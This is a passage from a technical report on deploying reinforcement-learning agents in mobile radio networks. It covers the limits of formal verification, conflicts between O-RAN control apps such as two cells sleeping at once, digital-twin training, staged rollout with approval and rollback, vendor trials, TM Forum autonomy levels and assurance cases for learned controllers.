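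Giving the verifier more weight by raising $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 0.75 cut delay by a further 42%, but it also cut the use of capacity by 10.1%. Verification also slowed training to about a fifth of Orca's speed.

An operator can enforce the first two rules more simply by using software to check each action, since each rule concerns a single action. For "Do not enlarge the window when delay is high", the software would check each new window and keep the old size if necessary. This would enforce the rule every time, whereas C3 could guarantee it for only 50–66% of decisions. C3's training is still useful because the agent then needs fewer corrections. It is more valuable for the robustness rule, which no filter can check from a single action.

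### What the proofs leave out

Zangooei and colleagues point out that a policy that always chose the same action would pass every robustness and directional test in diffRL. The rules describe how the agent reacts, but not whether the network works well as a result, as Sage's poor throughput showed earlier. A proof about KPIs would also need a model of how queues, radio signals and users respond.

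diffRL's proofs also concern one decision at a time. If a rule holds for every input in a range, it holds at each step for as long as the inputs stay in that range, however the network got there. But a series of acceptable steps can still do harm. An agent that may change an allocation by 15 units could move it up and down at every step without breaking the rule. C3 does not support rules about sequences, because these need a model of the network, and the k-induction proofs get around this by assuming that conditions stay the same.

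Measurements can be wrong in ways that no robustness rule covers. A proof with $\epsilon = 0.01$ protects against small errors, but a failed counter that reports zero may be wrong by the full range. The policy may also lack an important measurement, such as one that would have revealed Optus's failed emergency calls.

Someone also has to think of each rule. Zangooei and colleagues relied on experts, and suggest that software could in future propose directional rules by searching recorded traffic for inputs that consistently push an agent's decisions one way. Such a search would find an agent's consistent faults as readily as its correct behaviour. DeepRM always favoured the second job, for example, so an engineer would still have to decide which proposed rules describe correct behaviour.

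The policy that a verifier checks can differ from the program that runs in the network. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues explain that past verification competitions allowed a small numerical tolerance, so one tool could prove a rule while another found a counterexample, and both answers could count as correct. The 2026 rules remove most such conflicts, but results very close to a limit may still depend on the computer that runs the policy. Engineers also sometimes change the policy to make a proof possible. The original Aurora used a smooth function that many verifiers cannot handle, so the diffRL experiments used a version retrained with ReLUs, and a proof about that version does not apply to the original.

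Further training can also invalidate a proof. Zangooei and colleagues checked the video agent every 10,000 training steps and found that some queries with a "safe" result later became unsafe. Engineers therefore have to repeat the proofs after every update. At ten minutes a query, one solver could take up to 35 hours to run the 210 robustness queries for a large slicing agent in sequence, and an agent that keeps learning on a live network would have changed before the check was finished.

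## Several agents acting on one network

A verifier can prove that one agent's policy obeys a rule, but a live network may run many agents at once. Their combined actions can cut off users even when each agent obeys all its own rules.

### Two cells that both switch off

Suppose cells A and B cover the same streets, and each has its own energy-saving agent. Both agents follow the rule that a cell may sleep only if the other is awake. When traffic falls late at night, each agent's latest measurements show that the other cell is awake, so both agents switch off their cells and the streets lose coverage.

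Each check was correct when the agent made it, but the network needs a rule about the result of both actions:

$$\neg\,(\text{asleep}_A \wedge \text{asleep}_B).$$

Separate lists of permitted actions cannot express this rule properly. If "sleep" is on both lists, both agents may choose it at the same time, and if it is on only one, the other cell can never sleep to save energy. The agents have to coordinate to take turns sleeping.

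The two agents can cause the outage even if they act several seconds apart. If measurements take 10 seconds to arrive and each agent picks a random moment in the same minute, there is a 31% chance that both act before either receives data showing the other's decision. Agents that respond to the same drop in traffic would act this close together more often. If each agent also wakes its cell when it detects that the other is asleep, both cells may wake together and then both go back to sleep.

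*Energy Consumption Optimization in Radio Access Networks (ECO-RAN)* (2023) reports that sleep controllers working without communicating with each other reduced energy use by up to 10% in simulations of two areas of Aalborg, Denmark.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN Alliance divides conflicts between control applications into three kinds, which Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *PACIFISTA*, define as follows:

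- In a direct conflict, two applications control the same setting. In an example from *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (2024), an energy-saving app set a transmit power to 3 dBm (2 milliwatts), and a mobility app then set it to 50 dBm (100 watts).
- In an indirect conflict, they control different settings that have an observable effect on each other or on the same KPI. For example, one app changes how long a phone waits before switching cells, to prevent needless handovers, while a load-balancing app changes an offset that makes phones switch sooner.
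- In an implicit conflict, the settings also affect each other or a shared KPI, but the link is not observable in advance. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) gives the example of an energy-saving app that unexpectedly worsens a KPI on which a load-balancing app depends.

Papers differ in how they use the term "implicit conflict". *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) calls a conflict implicit when one app's setting changes another app's setting, whether or not anyone knows about the link.

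The sleeping cells are an example of indirect conflict, because each agent controls only its own cell but both affect coverage of the same streets. A detector that checked only for competing requests to change the same setting would miss this conflict.

### Ways to coordinate

Engineers could keep one of the two cells awake in several ways.

| Remedy | In the two-cell example | Information needed | Time needed |
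|---|---|---|---|
| Check before acting | A central component examines both requests and rejects one | All pending requests, and a rule or model linking the cells | One check per action |
| Detection afterwards | An alarm wakes a cell when coverage disappears | Coverage measurements and a log of recent changes | A measurement period plus the wake-up time, with users cut off meanwhile |
| Priority | A's request always wins | A ranking, and a way to recognise conflicts | Almost none |
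| Lock | An agent must hold the pair's only token while its cell sleeps | Which cells back each other up | One exchange of messages |
| Limit on simultaneous changes | The second agent waits, then finds the first cell asleep | Times of recent changes nearby | The waiting period |
| Joint training | The agents learn to take turns | A simulator containing both agents | Long training, then almost none |

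A lock fails safely in this example. If an agent crashes while holding the token, the other cell stays awake, which wastes energy but preserves coverage. Engineers can also make agents act in a set order. In *Towards Energy- and QoS-aware Load Balancing for 5G Advanced* (2025), an energy-saving rApp chooses which base stations to switch off, but a handover xApp must move their users and confirm that the moves succeeded before the stations switch off.

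A limit on simultaneous changes requires less knowledge of the network, but the waiting period between changes has to be longer than the measurement delay. The limit also has to apply to small areas, because 1,000 cells taking turns at one a minute would need almost 17 hours. Waking a cell should be exempt, since many cells may have to wake at once after a failure. Spacing out changes would also help engineers identify the one to reverse, which Rogers's engineers could not do.

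### Predicting conflicts before deployment

PACIFISTA runs each application alone in a test environment and records how often the application chooses each setting and what happens to the KPIs. It then compares the records of two applications and gives the pair a severity score from 0 to 1. The operator sets the highest acceptable score and ranks the applications, and PACIFISTA leaves out lower-ranked ones that would exceed that limit. The researchers collected at least 3,000 samples per application and slice, and each evaluation took about 20 seconds.

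PACIFISTA was tested on an emulated base station with six phones. Some of the applications set each slice's capacity at random around a fixed average. Running two of these together reduced broadband throughput by 16% when their averages were similar and by 32% when they were very different. But the pair with similar averages also shortened the low-delay slice's queue by 84%, so the operator has to decide which slice matters more.

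At least one published score looks wrong. Two applications score exactly 0 against each other, which should mean that they affect the KPIs identically, but they score 0.33 and 0.59 against the same third application. If the maximum allowed score were 0.25, PACIFISTA would let the first two run together.

A severity score does not predict how the network will perform. The successor system from Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, does, by assuming that the latest command always wins. If application $i$ acts every $\tau_i$ seconds, its share of influence is

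$$w_i = \frac{1/\tau_i}{\sum_j 1/\tau_j}.$$

The software averages the KPI distributions it recorded for each app alone, weighting each app by how often it acts. An energy-saving app that acts every 2 seconds gets five times the weight of a throughput app that acts every 10 seconds.

On an emulator with three phones, the average gap between predicted and measured KPI distributions was at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. But for queue length, the largest gap at any one point was 0.18–0.28, more than the 0.13 between the two apps when each ran alone.

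The method also assumes that an app behaves the same way when another app is running. An RL agent may not, because it responds to a network state that the other app has changed. Brach del Prever and colleagues warn that the method's predictions may be less accurate when apps react strongly to each other.

### Resolving conflicts during operation

In *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) tested conflict detection and resolution with real radio transmissions. The framework reduced the variability of download throughput by 78%, which doesn't necessarily mean that downloads were faster.

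Priorities are quick to apply, but the wrong ranking can do harm. In *ACCoRD*, Adamczyk and Kliks (2026) simulated one app that tries to make handovers reliable and another that balances load. They compared fixed priorities with ACCoRD, an RL agent that can accept a conflicting request, reject it, or move the setting by one step. The table shows a weighted count of dropped connections, blocked calls and needless handovers, so lower is better.

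| Method | 57 phones | 76 phones | 100 phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict handling | 303 | 424 | 583 |
| Priority to the handover app | 292 | 413 | 569 |
| Priority to the load-balancing app | 330 | 449 | 603 |
| ACCoRD | 298 | 403 | 550 |

Giving priority to load balancing was worse than doing nothing. ACCoRD did best with more phones, after 10,000 seconds of simulated training. Its calculations take a few milliseconds at most. In one run the researchers examined, it rejected every request in nearly 64% of conflicts. A fixed rule that always rejected conflicting requests might have done almost as well, but the researchers did not test one. An operator would also need evidence that ACCoRD itself is safe, since it is another learning agent.

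Some conflicts end without intervention. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) simulates a coverage app that requests more transmit power while an energy app requests less. The software predicts the weakest signal after both changes, with a margin of 3.36 decibels based on past errors. It permits both changes if the signal would stay above the required minimum even at the bottom of the margin. If the signal would miss the minimum even at the top, the software reduces or blocks the power cut. Otherwise it delays the cut for up to two half-second cycles while it waits for new measurements.

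The signal was below the limit at 92.8% of decisions without conflict handling, at 78.5% when the coverage app always had priority, and at 58.2% with the new method. These rates are high partly because the coverage app requests more power only when the signal is already weak. The method's statistical guarantee covers only the conflicts that the software lets through. These were 4.8% of the total, and none led to a breach.

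Software can also try out actions in a digital twin. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a twin to choose a transmit power between the two apps' requests. When the twin's predictions stop matching live measurements, the system returns to the best setting it has already observed. In simulations with a 10-decibel error in the twin, this fallback kept throughput at about 64 megabits per second, compared with 53 for a system that always relied on the twin. The twin was accurate for the first ten steps, which gave the system time to find a good setting.

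### Including the neighbours in the reward

Engineers can also make each agent account for its effect on nearby cells. Mendo, Outes-Carnero and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Common Policy for Antenna Tilt Optimization*, did this at Ericsson with one tilt agent per cell and a policy that all the agents shared. Each agent's state included congestion in neighbouring cells, and its reward was the relative change in

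$$M = 1 + 0.5\,(G + G_n - C - C_n).$$

$G$ is the share of the cell's traffic with good coverage and quality, and $C$ is its congestion. $G_n$ and $C_n$ are the same measures averaged over the nearest neighbours, weighted by how much their coverage overlaps with the cell's. If a tilt step raises $G$ by 0.04 but lowers $G_n$ by 0.06, $M$ falls, so the agent learns to avoid that step even though it improves its own cell.

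The agents trained on a simulated network of 57 cells and then adjusted 183 cells in a larger one, over 300 tests of 20 steps each. Good traffic rose by 16.3% with expert rules, 27.6% with agents that ignored their neighbours and 31.6% with agents that took them into account. The paper's text describes the gain with neighbours included as 70.0% higher than without, but 31.6% is only about 14% higher than 27.6%. When the agents continued learning during the test, the improvement peaked at 34.0% after 14 steps and then fell to 32.4%.

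This method would not reliably keep one of the two cells awake, because measurements show only what a neighbour has already done. The tilt agents moved only one degree at a time, which limited the damage from a bad combination of steps, but a cell cannot go to sleep in small steps.

Agents could instead share their intentions. *Team Learning-Based Resource Allocation for Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN)* (2022) proposed training xApps as a team to eliminate conflicts. Lu and colleagues report that cooperative learning significantly outperformed independent training in O-RAN experiments, but they list cooperation between different vendors' products as an open problem.

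### Adapting to a different partner

Joint training also creates a problem when an operator replaces one vendor's app with another's. Ko, Jeong and Hong (2026) address this in *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications*. Their system, ATTUNE, combines an rApp that puts cells to sleep with an xApp that balances load.

Only the energy-saving app has a constraint. The long-run average share of users who have no coverage, or get less than 80% of the data rate they need, must stay below a limit such as 5%. The load balancer's reward falls when users get poor service or change cells.

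In ordinary constrained training, the penalty weight $\lambda$ is no longer used once training ends. ATTUNE makes it an input to the energy-saving policy, which trains with many different values. After deployment, software compares the measured share of poorly served users, $\hat V$, with the target $V^\star$ and updates the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda \exp\left(\eta\,\frac{\hat V - V^\star}{V^\star}\right).$$

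With $\eta = 0.5$ and a target of 5%, a measurement of 8% raises $\lambda$ by 35%, and the policy keeps more cells awake. Neither app retrains or exchanges settings with the other.

Ko and colleagues simulated seven cells and 100 users. With the target share of poorly served users set at 3%, 5% and 10%, the actual shares averaged 3.0%, 4.9% and 9.8%. ATTUNE saved about as much energy as policies trained separately for each target, which used 21–32% less energy than a network with every cell awake. With only 50 users, ATTUNE saved 46.9%, compared with 40.1% for an earlier method with a fixed policy.

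The researchers then paired energy-saving apps with load balancers from other training runs. With a fixed $\lambda$, 10 of the 20 pairs exceeded the 5% limit. Updating $\lambda$ reduced this to three pairs, which exceeded the limit by at most 0.07 percentage points, and also lowering the target to 4.8% brought all 20 within the limit. These partners had the same design and reward, so a competitor's product would be a harder test. When the two apps had trained under different traffic loads, updates brought 18 of 20 pairs close to the target in one arrangement but only 12 in the other.

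Updating $\lambda$ did not keep ATTUNE within the 5% limit on poorly served users when the network was overloaded. The share was 10.7% with 125 users and 27.6% with 150. Even keeping every cell awake did not meet the limit, but a simple rule against switching off cells in unusually heavy traffic did better than ATTUNE, reducing the shares to 9.2% and 24.3%.

Adaptation is also slow. ATTUNE typically took 11 simulated daily cycles to settle after a change of partner and 18–19 after a change in load, including the ten cycles used to measure the result. If each cycle stands for a real day, users could have poor service for weeks while the average recovers.

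ATTUNE avoids the two-cell problem because one app controls all seven cells and software ensures that every sleeping cell has an active neighbour. If two vendors ran such apps in adjoining areas, the problem could return at the border between them.

### Who owns a network-wide rule

The operator has to be responsible for a rule such as "these two cells must never be in sleep mode at the same time", because a vendor can test its own app but may have no access to a competitor's. Regulators are also likely to pursue the operator, as Australia's did with Optus, even when a supplier chose the faulty procedure.

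PACIFISTA still requires each developer to list the settings its app controls and the measurements it uses. The system that Wadud and colleagues tested requires the operator to register each protected KPI, a validated model of how a setting affects it, and the corrections the software may make. Adamczyk and Kliks consider it impractical to rely on non-standard information from apps when several vendors are involved.

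Someone also has to repeat the checks when a vendor updates its product. Ten applications form 45 pairs, and an update to one application means checking nine pairs again under every traffic condition the operator has tested. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) notes that the accuracy of checks before deployment depends on offline records such as these test results.

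Almohammedi and colleagues favour a separate coordination layer that requires no changes to the apps, but that layer has to receive every relevant command. ACCoRD examines xApp commands in the faster controller, but an rApp can switch off a base station through a different management interface. A check in the faster controller alone could therefore miss the command that puts the second cell to sleep. Both controllers need to check the same up-to-date record of sleeping cells and reserve each change in it before making that change.

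## From digital twin to live network

Most of the tests described so far ran in simulators or on small testbeds, and an agent that passes them may still fail on a live network. Engineers can limit the damage by giving it authority in stages. The agent first trains in a digital twin, and engineers evaluate it on records of past operation. It then runs alongside the existing controller without acting. Next it recommends changes for engineers to approve, and later makes small changes itself in a few cells. It controls more of the network only after these stages, with software that automatically reverses bad changes.

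### Training in a digital twin

Ericsson (2021) describes two types of digital twin. A simulator models how a network behaves in hypothetical scenarios, which is often enough to show general trade-offs. An emulator contains a partial copy of the live network, so its results are more accurate, but it has to process far more data. Engineers can use either to rehearse events they would never cause deliberately, such as three neighbouring base stations failing at once.

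The weakness of a twin is the sim-to-real gap, which Lu and colleagues describe as the performance a policy loses when it moves from the simulator to the physical network. One way to write it is

$$\text{gap} = J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*_{\text{real}}) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi_{\text{sim}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ is the policy from the simulator, $\pi^*_{\text{real}}$ is the best possible policy for the real network, and $J_{\text{real}}$ is the return on the real network. Nobody knows the best possible policy, so in practice engineers compare the agent with the strongest controller they have. If that controller is poor, the gap will look smaller than it is.

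Some of the gap comes from things the simulator leaves out. *MORPH* (2026) lists retransmissions of corrupted data, the capacity that control messages use, and processing delays. An agent trained without delays, for example, will treat old measurements as current. Training on a physical testbed avoids these omissions, but learning there is slow and sometimes unstable, and a testbed covers few conditions.

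One remedy is to train in many different simulated networks, so that the agent can't depend on the details of one. Mendo and colleagues trained their tilt agents at Ericsson this way. Before each of 500 training episodes, they reset the distance between base stations (1 to 2.5 kilometres), the antenna heights (16 to 30 metres), the frequency and the amount of traffic. But the base stations always formed a regular pattern with users spread evenly around them, unlike in a real city. Varying the settings also can't add effects that the simulator lacks.

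Engineers can also calibrate the twin with real measurements and then allow for the error that remains. *How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks* (Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues, 2025) reviews both approaches. One method, prediction-powered inference, uses a few real measurements to correct a large amount of twin data. Suppose a twin predicts an average throughput of 50 megabits per second over 10,000 situations. Engineers measure 100 of those situations on the real network and find that the twin's predictions were 6 megabits per second too high on average, so they correct the estimate to 44. In training, engineers can apply the same kind of correction to the error that the learning algorithm tries to reduce. Because the correction is an average, it may be badly wrong for a particular cell.

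Real measurements take time to collect. In *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning Training over Digital Twin Enabled Multi-fidelity Networks*, a second learning program decides how much of a tilt agent's training data should come from the physical network rather than the digital twin. This reduced data-collection delay by up to 28% compared with a version that trained the tilt agent by a standard method. However, the "physical" network in these tests was also simulated, so the researchers chose how inaccurate the twin would be.

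A basic check on a twin is whether it ranks known settings correctly. Illian, Khalili and colleagues (2026), in *Cells on Autopilot*, used data from a Brazilian operator to simulate how phones choose between cells. The operator had measured faster downloads with one set of thresholds than with another, and the simulator ranked the two sets in the same order. In that simulator, their RL agent outperformed the better set by up to 167%. The matching order is some evidence that the simulator predicts the direction of one change correctly, but it is weak evidence for a gain that large, which probably depends on settings nobody has measured.

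### Old records and parallel running

Records of past operation come from the real network, so they include the delays and retransmissions that a simulator may omit. But they show only what happened after the actions that the old controller chose. To estimate how a new policy would have done, engineers can give more weight to the records where the old controller happened to do what the new policy would do. For an agent that considers only the next reward, a standard estimate is

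$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i \mid s_i)}\, r_i,$$

where $\pi_b$ is the old controller's policy. Suppose the old controller tilts down 2% of the time in some state, and the new agent would always tilt down there. Each recorded downtilt counts 50 times and every other record counts zero, so 1,000 records contain only about 20 useful ones. If the old controller never tilted down in that state, there is no evidence at all about the new agent's choice. The records of the rule-based tilt controller described earlier probably had many such gaps.

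The next stage, often called shadow mode, gives the agent live measurements and logs the actions it would have taken. Engineers can check whether measurements arrive late or go missing, whether the agent decides in time, and how often its proposals break a domain rule. They can't tell whether the proposals would have worked, because none of them are carried out.

Shadow mode also shows engineers only the agent's first step. Suppose an agent would increase an antenna's downtilt from 5° to 9°, one degree at a time. Because its proposals aren't applied, the antenna stays at 5° and the agent keeps proposing 6°. A log of 500 proposals may therefore contain the same decision 500 times, without showing what the agent would do once the antenna reached 6°.

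### Approval, small changes and rollback

When engineers must approve each recommendation, they finally see the effects of some of the agent's choices. A rejected proposal may also point to a domain rule that nobody had written down. But the results reflect the engineers' judgement as well as the agent's, so the agent may do worse once they stop checking. If they reject 20 of 200 proposals and the other 180 work well, the trial has no failures, but nobody knows how many of the 20 would have cut off users.

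Approval also becomes impractical when changes are frequent. Fierce Network's *MWC 2026* (2026) reported that T-Mobile's automated system in the United States made close to 30,000 changes in three days during a storm in January 2026. At one minute per change, checking them all would have taken about 500 hours, or seven people working around the clock. NVIDIA's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI* recommends explicit approval thresholds in higher-risk areas. An operator might let an agent tilt an antenna by one degree without approval but require it for routing changes.

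For the first unsupervised changes, engineers can choose cells whose neighbours cover the same streets, so that one bad antenna tilt leaves nobody without service. They can also keep each step small, as Mendo and colleagues did. Such a trial shows the effects on real users, but success in overlapping cells is weak evidence of how the agent will perform in a cell that provides a valley's only coverage. A trial in a few cells may also miss conflicts that appear only when hundreds of cells change at once.

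Once the agent is in wider use, software can save the configuration before each change, monitor the KPIs, and restore the old setting if they worsen. A baseline controller would choose a new action for the present conditions, but a rollback restores an old setting, which may no longer be safe. Suppose cell A tilts down, and its neighbour B then tilts up to cover the streets that A has left. If B's KPIs worsen and the software restores only B's old tilt, those streets lose coverage, even though both cells are at settings that worked before. The software therefore has to track which changes depend on each other and reverse them together.

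### Ericsson's trials in Spain and Switzerland

The throughput and power gains that Ericsson cited in 2022 came from two older trials, which it had described in the article *AI: enhancing customer experience in a complex 5G world* in its June 2021 *Mobility Report*. The article's chart for the trial at MásMóvil, a Spanish operator, runs from November to December, so that trial probably took place in late 2020. Ericsson gives no dates for the trial at Swisscom, in Switzerland.

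| | MásMóvil, Málaga | Swisscom, Ticino |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Antenna tilt | Transmit power, then antenna tilt |
| Cells selected | 127 of 267 | 100 of 163 |
| Digital twin | Simulator | Emulator for power, simulator for tilt |
| Changes to the live network | Eight rounds over five weeks | Two rounds of power and tilt changes |
| Busy-hour or average result | Download throughput up 12%, congestion close to zero | Power down 20%, download throughput up 5.5% |

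At MásMóvil, the agent trained in a simulator, then kept learning from the live network while adjusting antenna tilts. The trial skipped the approval stage, and no engineer took part in the agent's decisions or filtered its changes. The slow pace gave some protection, because rounds averaged more than four days apart and each antenna could move at most eight times.

The 12% gain is hard to interpret because Ericsson did not publish results for the other 140 cells, which it monitored as a benchmark. Some of the gain could have come from seasonal changes in network use. The benchmark cells would have been an imperfect comparison anyway, because some were neighbours of the adjusted cells.

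Switzerland strictly limits radiated power, so Swisscom wanted to reduce the power of its existing 4G cells to leave room for a new layer of 4G and 5G. The first round cut power by 10% and raised throughput by 12%. After the second, the total power cut was 20%, but the throughput gain had shrunk to 5.5%. Giving up more than half of the throughput gain for a further power cut may be a good trade under a strict legal limit. The base stations' electricity use fell by only 3.4%.

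The power settings came entirely from the emulator, and engineers applied the final values directly to the network. That part of the trial therefore tested the emulator and its settings. It provides no evidence about how an agent would behave if it controlled power on a live network and responded to each result.

These are the vendor's own figures. Ericsson does not say whether any change harmed users or had to be reversed, and it reports overall results without figures for the worst cell. The trials show that RL can improve a live network's average performance, but not how often it caused harm.

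### What runs in live networks now

More recent announcements mostly describe other kinds of AI. The table shows three systems that operators were using on live networks in 2025 or 2026.

| System | Type of AI | What it can change | Approval | Limits described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian | Language-model agents | Network resources and configuration | Acts autonomously; no approval rule given | None |
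| Ericsson's scheduler, at T-Mobile and EE | Neural network that predicts radio conditions | Data rate of transmissions to phones | Too fast for individual approval | None in the announcements |
| T-Mobile's self-organising network and Dynamic CX | "AI", method not specified | Antenna tilt, power and capacity | Little manual intervention | High traffic overrides energy saving |

Deutsche Telekom announced in November 2025 that RAN Guardian was live. It consists of several agents built with Google's Gemini 2.5. One searches public listings and social media for upcoming events, another checks whether nearby cells can handle the crowd, and a third carries out changes and records the results. The company says work that took about an hour now takes a few minutes. It does not say how large a change the system may make, or what happens if a false report of an event passes the system's automatic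 checks.

Ericsson's scheduler works at a much smaller scale, predicting radio conditions and choosing how fast to send data to each phone. In trials on T-Mobile's live network, it raised download throughput by up to 15% compared with rule-based methods, according to Ericsson (2026). BT has since installed it across its EE network in London, where average throughput rose by 26%, as Voice&Data's *BT and Ericsson deploy AI scheduler across EE's London network* reports. Neither announcement mentions RL. A bad scheduling decision does less harm than a bad tilt, because if the base station sends data too fast for the phone to decode, it sends the data again within milliseconds. The scheduler is also limited to standard transmission formats, the only ones phones can decode.

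Other neural-network functions are less advanced. Nokia (2026) reported laboratory results with Deutsche Telekom for software that estimates the state of the radio channel, and said BT was preparing a live trial in Birmingham for 2027.

T-Mobile's system most resembles the tilt agents described earlier. When a site fails, the software tilts up a neighbouring antenna to cover the gap. After the January storm, 68% of customers reconnected within an hour and 98% within eight hours, the company's technology chief said in another of Fierce Network's *MWC 2026* reports. These figures do not show how many would have reconnected without the tilt changes.

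In June T-Mobile introduced Dynamic CX, which prepares the network for crowds, after testing it at about 380 events. It also handles one of the conflicts between control applications by overriding the energy-saving software if a crowd gathers at midnight, when that software predicts little traffic, according to Fierce Network's *T-Mobile claims Level 4.5 autonomy with new AI-powered Dynamic CX* (2026). By September, the company's technology chief was saying that the network could reorganise itself "without a lot of manual intervention" (Fierce Network's *T-Mobile CTO* (2026)). T-Mobile has not said what stops a harmful change to an antenna's tilt.

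None of these announcements identifies an RL controller. Companies don't always disclose how they train their software, so RL agents may be running unannounced. But the two Ericsson trials, both more than five years old, remain the clearest published examples of RL changing live mobile networks.

### What the autonomy levels measure

Operators often describe their progress using six levels defined by TM Forum, an industry association. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) sets them out as follows.

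| Level | Name | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Helps with monitoring, while people carry out all changing tasks |
| 1 | Assisted | Carries out specific repetitive tasks that people have set up |
| 2 | Partial | Runs some equipment automatically under fixed rules |
| 3 | Conditional | Senses changes and adjusts parts of the network under programmable policies |
| 4 | High | Predicts problems and makes decisions across several parts of the network |
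| 5 | Full | Manages all services and parts of the network throughout their life |

The largest change comes at Level 4, where the system makes the decisions that people made with the help of machines at Level 3. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) points out that people still help set the goals at Level 4 and that the level applies only to selected scenarios. A scenario is one type of work in one part of the network, such as handling faults in the RAN.

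For example, the Australian broadband company NBN Co reached Level 4 in June 2026 for handling a weather condition that bends radio signals. Its system predicts the problem, carries out a fix and can reverse the fix, with no human intervention "in the standard operational flow". That leaves open how often people have to handle cases outside that flow.

An operator can therefore have a few Level 4 scenarios but a much lower level overall. By June, TM Forum had validated 40 scenarios at 17 operators. T-Mobile itself rated Dynamic CX at Level 4.5. In TM Forum's 2026 survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% said their company was at Level 3 or above overall, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks, says TM Forum* (2026). TM Forum puts most operators between Levels 2 and 3, while a study by the consultancy Accenture put 79% at Level 0 or 1. These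 differences suggest that the scores depend heavily on who assigns them, and TM Forum itself found its evaluation tool too subjective.

Scores also vary between types of work. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* analyses self-assessments by 45 operators. Energy efficiency averaged 3.9, while managing changes to equipment and configuration averaged 1.9, the lowest of the areas tested. The AT&T, Rogers and Optus outages all began with such changes. TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* attributes most outages to human error during changes, which is a good reason to automate them, although the low score shows that operators have found this hard.

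Autonomy levels describe how much of the work software does, not whether the system is safe. An agent could make every decision itself and still leave a village without coverage. "You can be at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted," TM Forum's Guy Lupo said in TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* (2026). In a survey by TM Forum and IBM, 72% of operators believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence for it.

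## The evidence an assurance case would need

An operator that calls its agent trustworthy should be able to give reasons that others can check. Engineers set out such reasons in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Carmakers use them to show that they comply with safety standards, and developers have also written them for medical devices, according to *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024).

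### Claims, evidence and doubts

An assurance case starts from one claim that engineers can test. The claim should specify the network, the limits on the agent and the acceptable rate of harm. For an agent that adjusts antenna tilt, it might be that in these 21 cells, with the present antennas and software, an agent that moves each antenna by at most one degree every 15 minutes causes a loss of coverage no more than once in a million decisions. At 2,016 decisions a day, this would allow about one harmful change every 16 months.

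Somebody has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) suggests basing limits on acceptable performance on how an existing system performs, on safety standards, or on the views of experts and users. The existing tilt controller is the obvious comparison, but to use it the operator has to know how often it cuts people off.

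Engineers split the top claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a test, a proof or a record to support it. They also look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a log showing that a tilt step opened a coverage hole. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the support for the claim. For example, if the coverage counter stopped updating halfway through a trial, the trial can't show that the agent did no harm, even if it did none.

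*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that engineers have to remove a doubt, reduce its effect or accept it as a remaining risk. For the stuck counter, they could repeat the trial, add a second source of measurements, or record the gap and let whoever approves the deployment decide. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) observes that existing assurance cases work poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning, and calls for a systematic search for such doubts, which it terms defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies doubts found in published cases, which gives reviewers a list to start from.

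### Methods for learned components

AMLAS divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it, and engineers may have to return to an earlier stage if a later one fails. The guidance mainly concerns supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of examples. An RL agent generates its examples by acting, so engineers cannot simply inspect a dataset before training.

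*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method for RL. It replaces the datasets with three plans: one for training, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification by an independent team. The developers cannot see the verification plan while they build the agent. If the agent trains in a simulator, engineers also need evidence that the simulator matches the real system and covers its operating conditions.

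The example is a simulated delivery vehicle with limited energy that has to reach its destination while avoiding an obstacle and several unsafe zones.

| Requirement | Developers' 1,000 random trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
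| Collide in no more than 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The agent passed both sets of random trials but did not meet the first two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the planning stage. Similar tests for a tilt agent might start with a failed neighbouring cell or an antenna already close to its limit.

Even the results that passed are weak evidence. An average of 15.9 time steps doesn't show that every mission stayed below 20. An agent with a true success rate of 59%, which is too low, would still score 60.2% or better in more than a fifth of such 1,000-trial tests.

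The RL safety cases that Imrie and colleagues review are for vehicles. One, for a small self-driving car, applied only three AMLAS stages, after the RL component had been built. There seems to be no published assurance case for an RL agent that controls a telecoms network.

### A case for the tilt agent

To support the top claim about the 21 cells, engineers would need at least six sub-claims.

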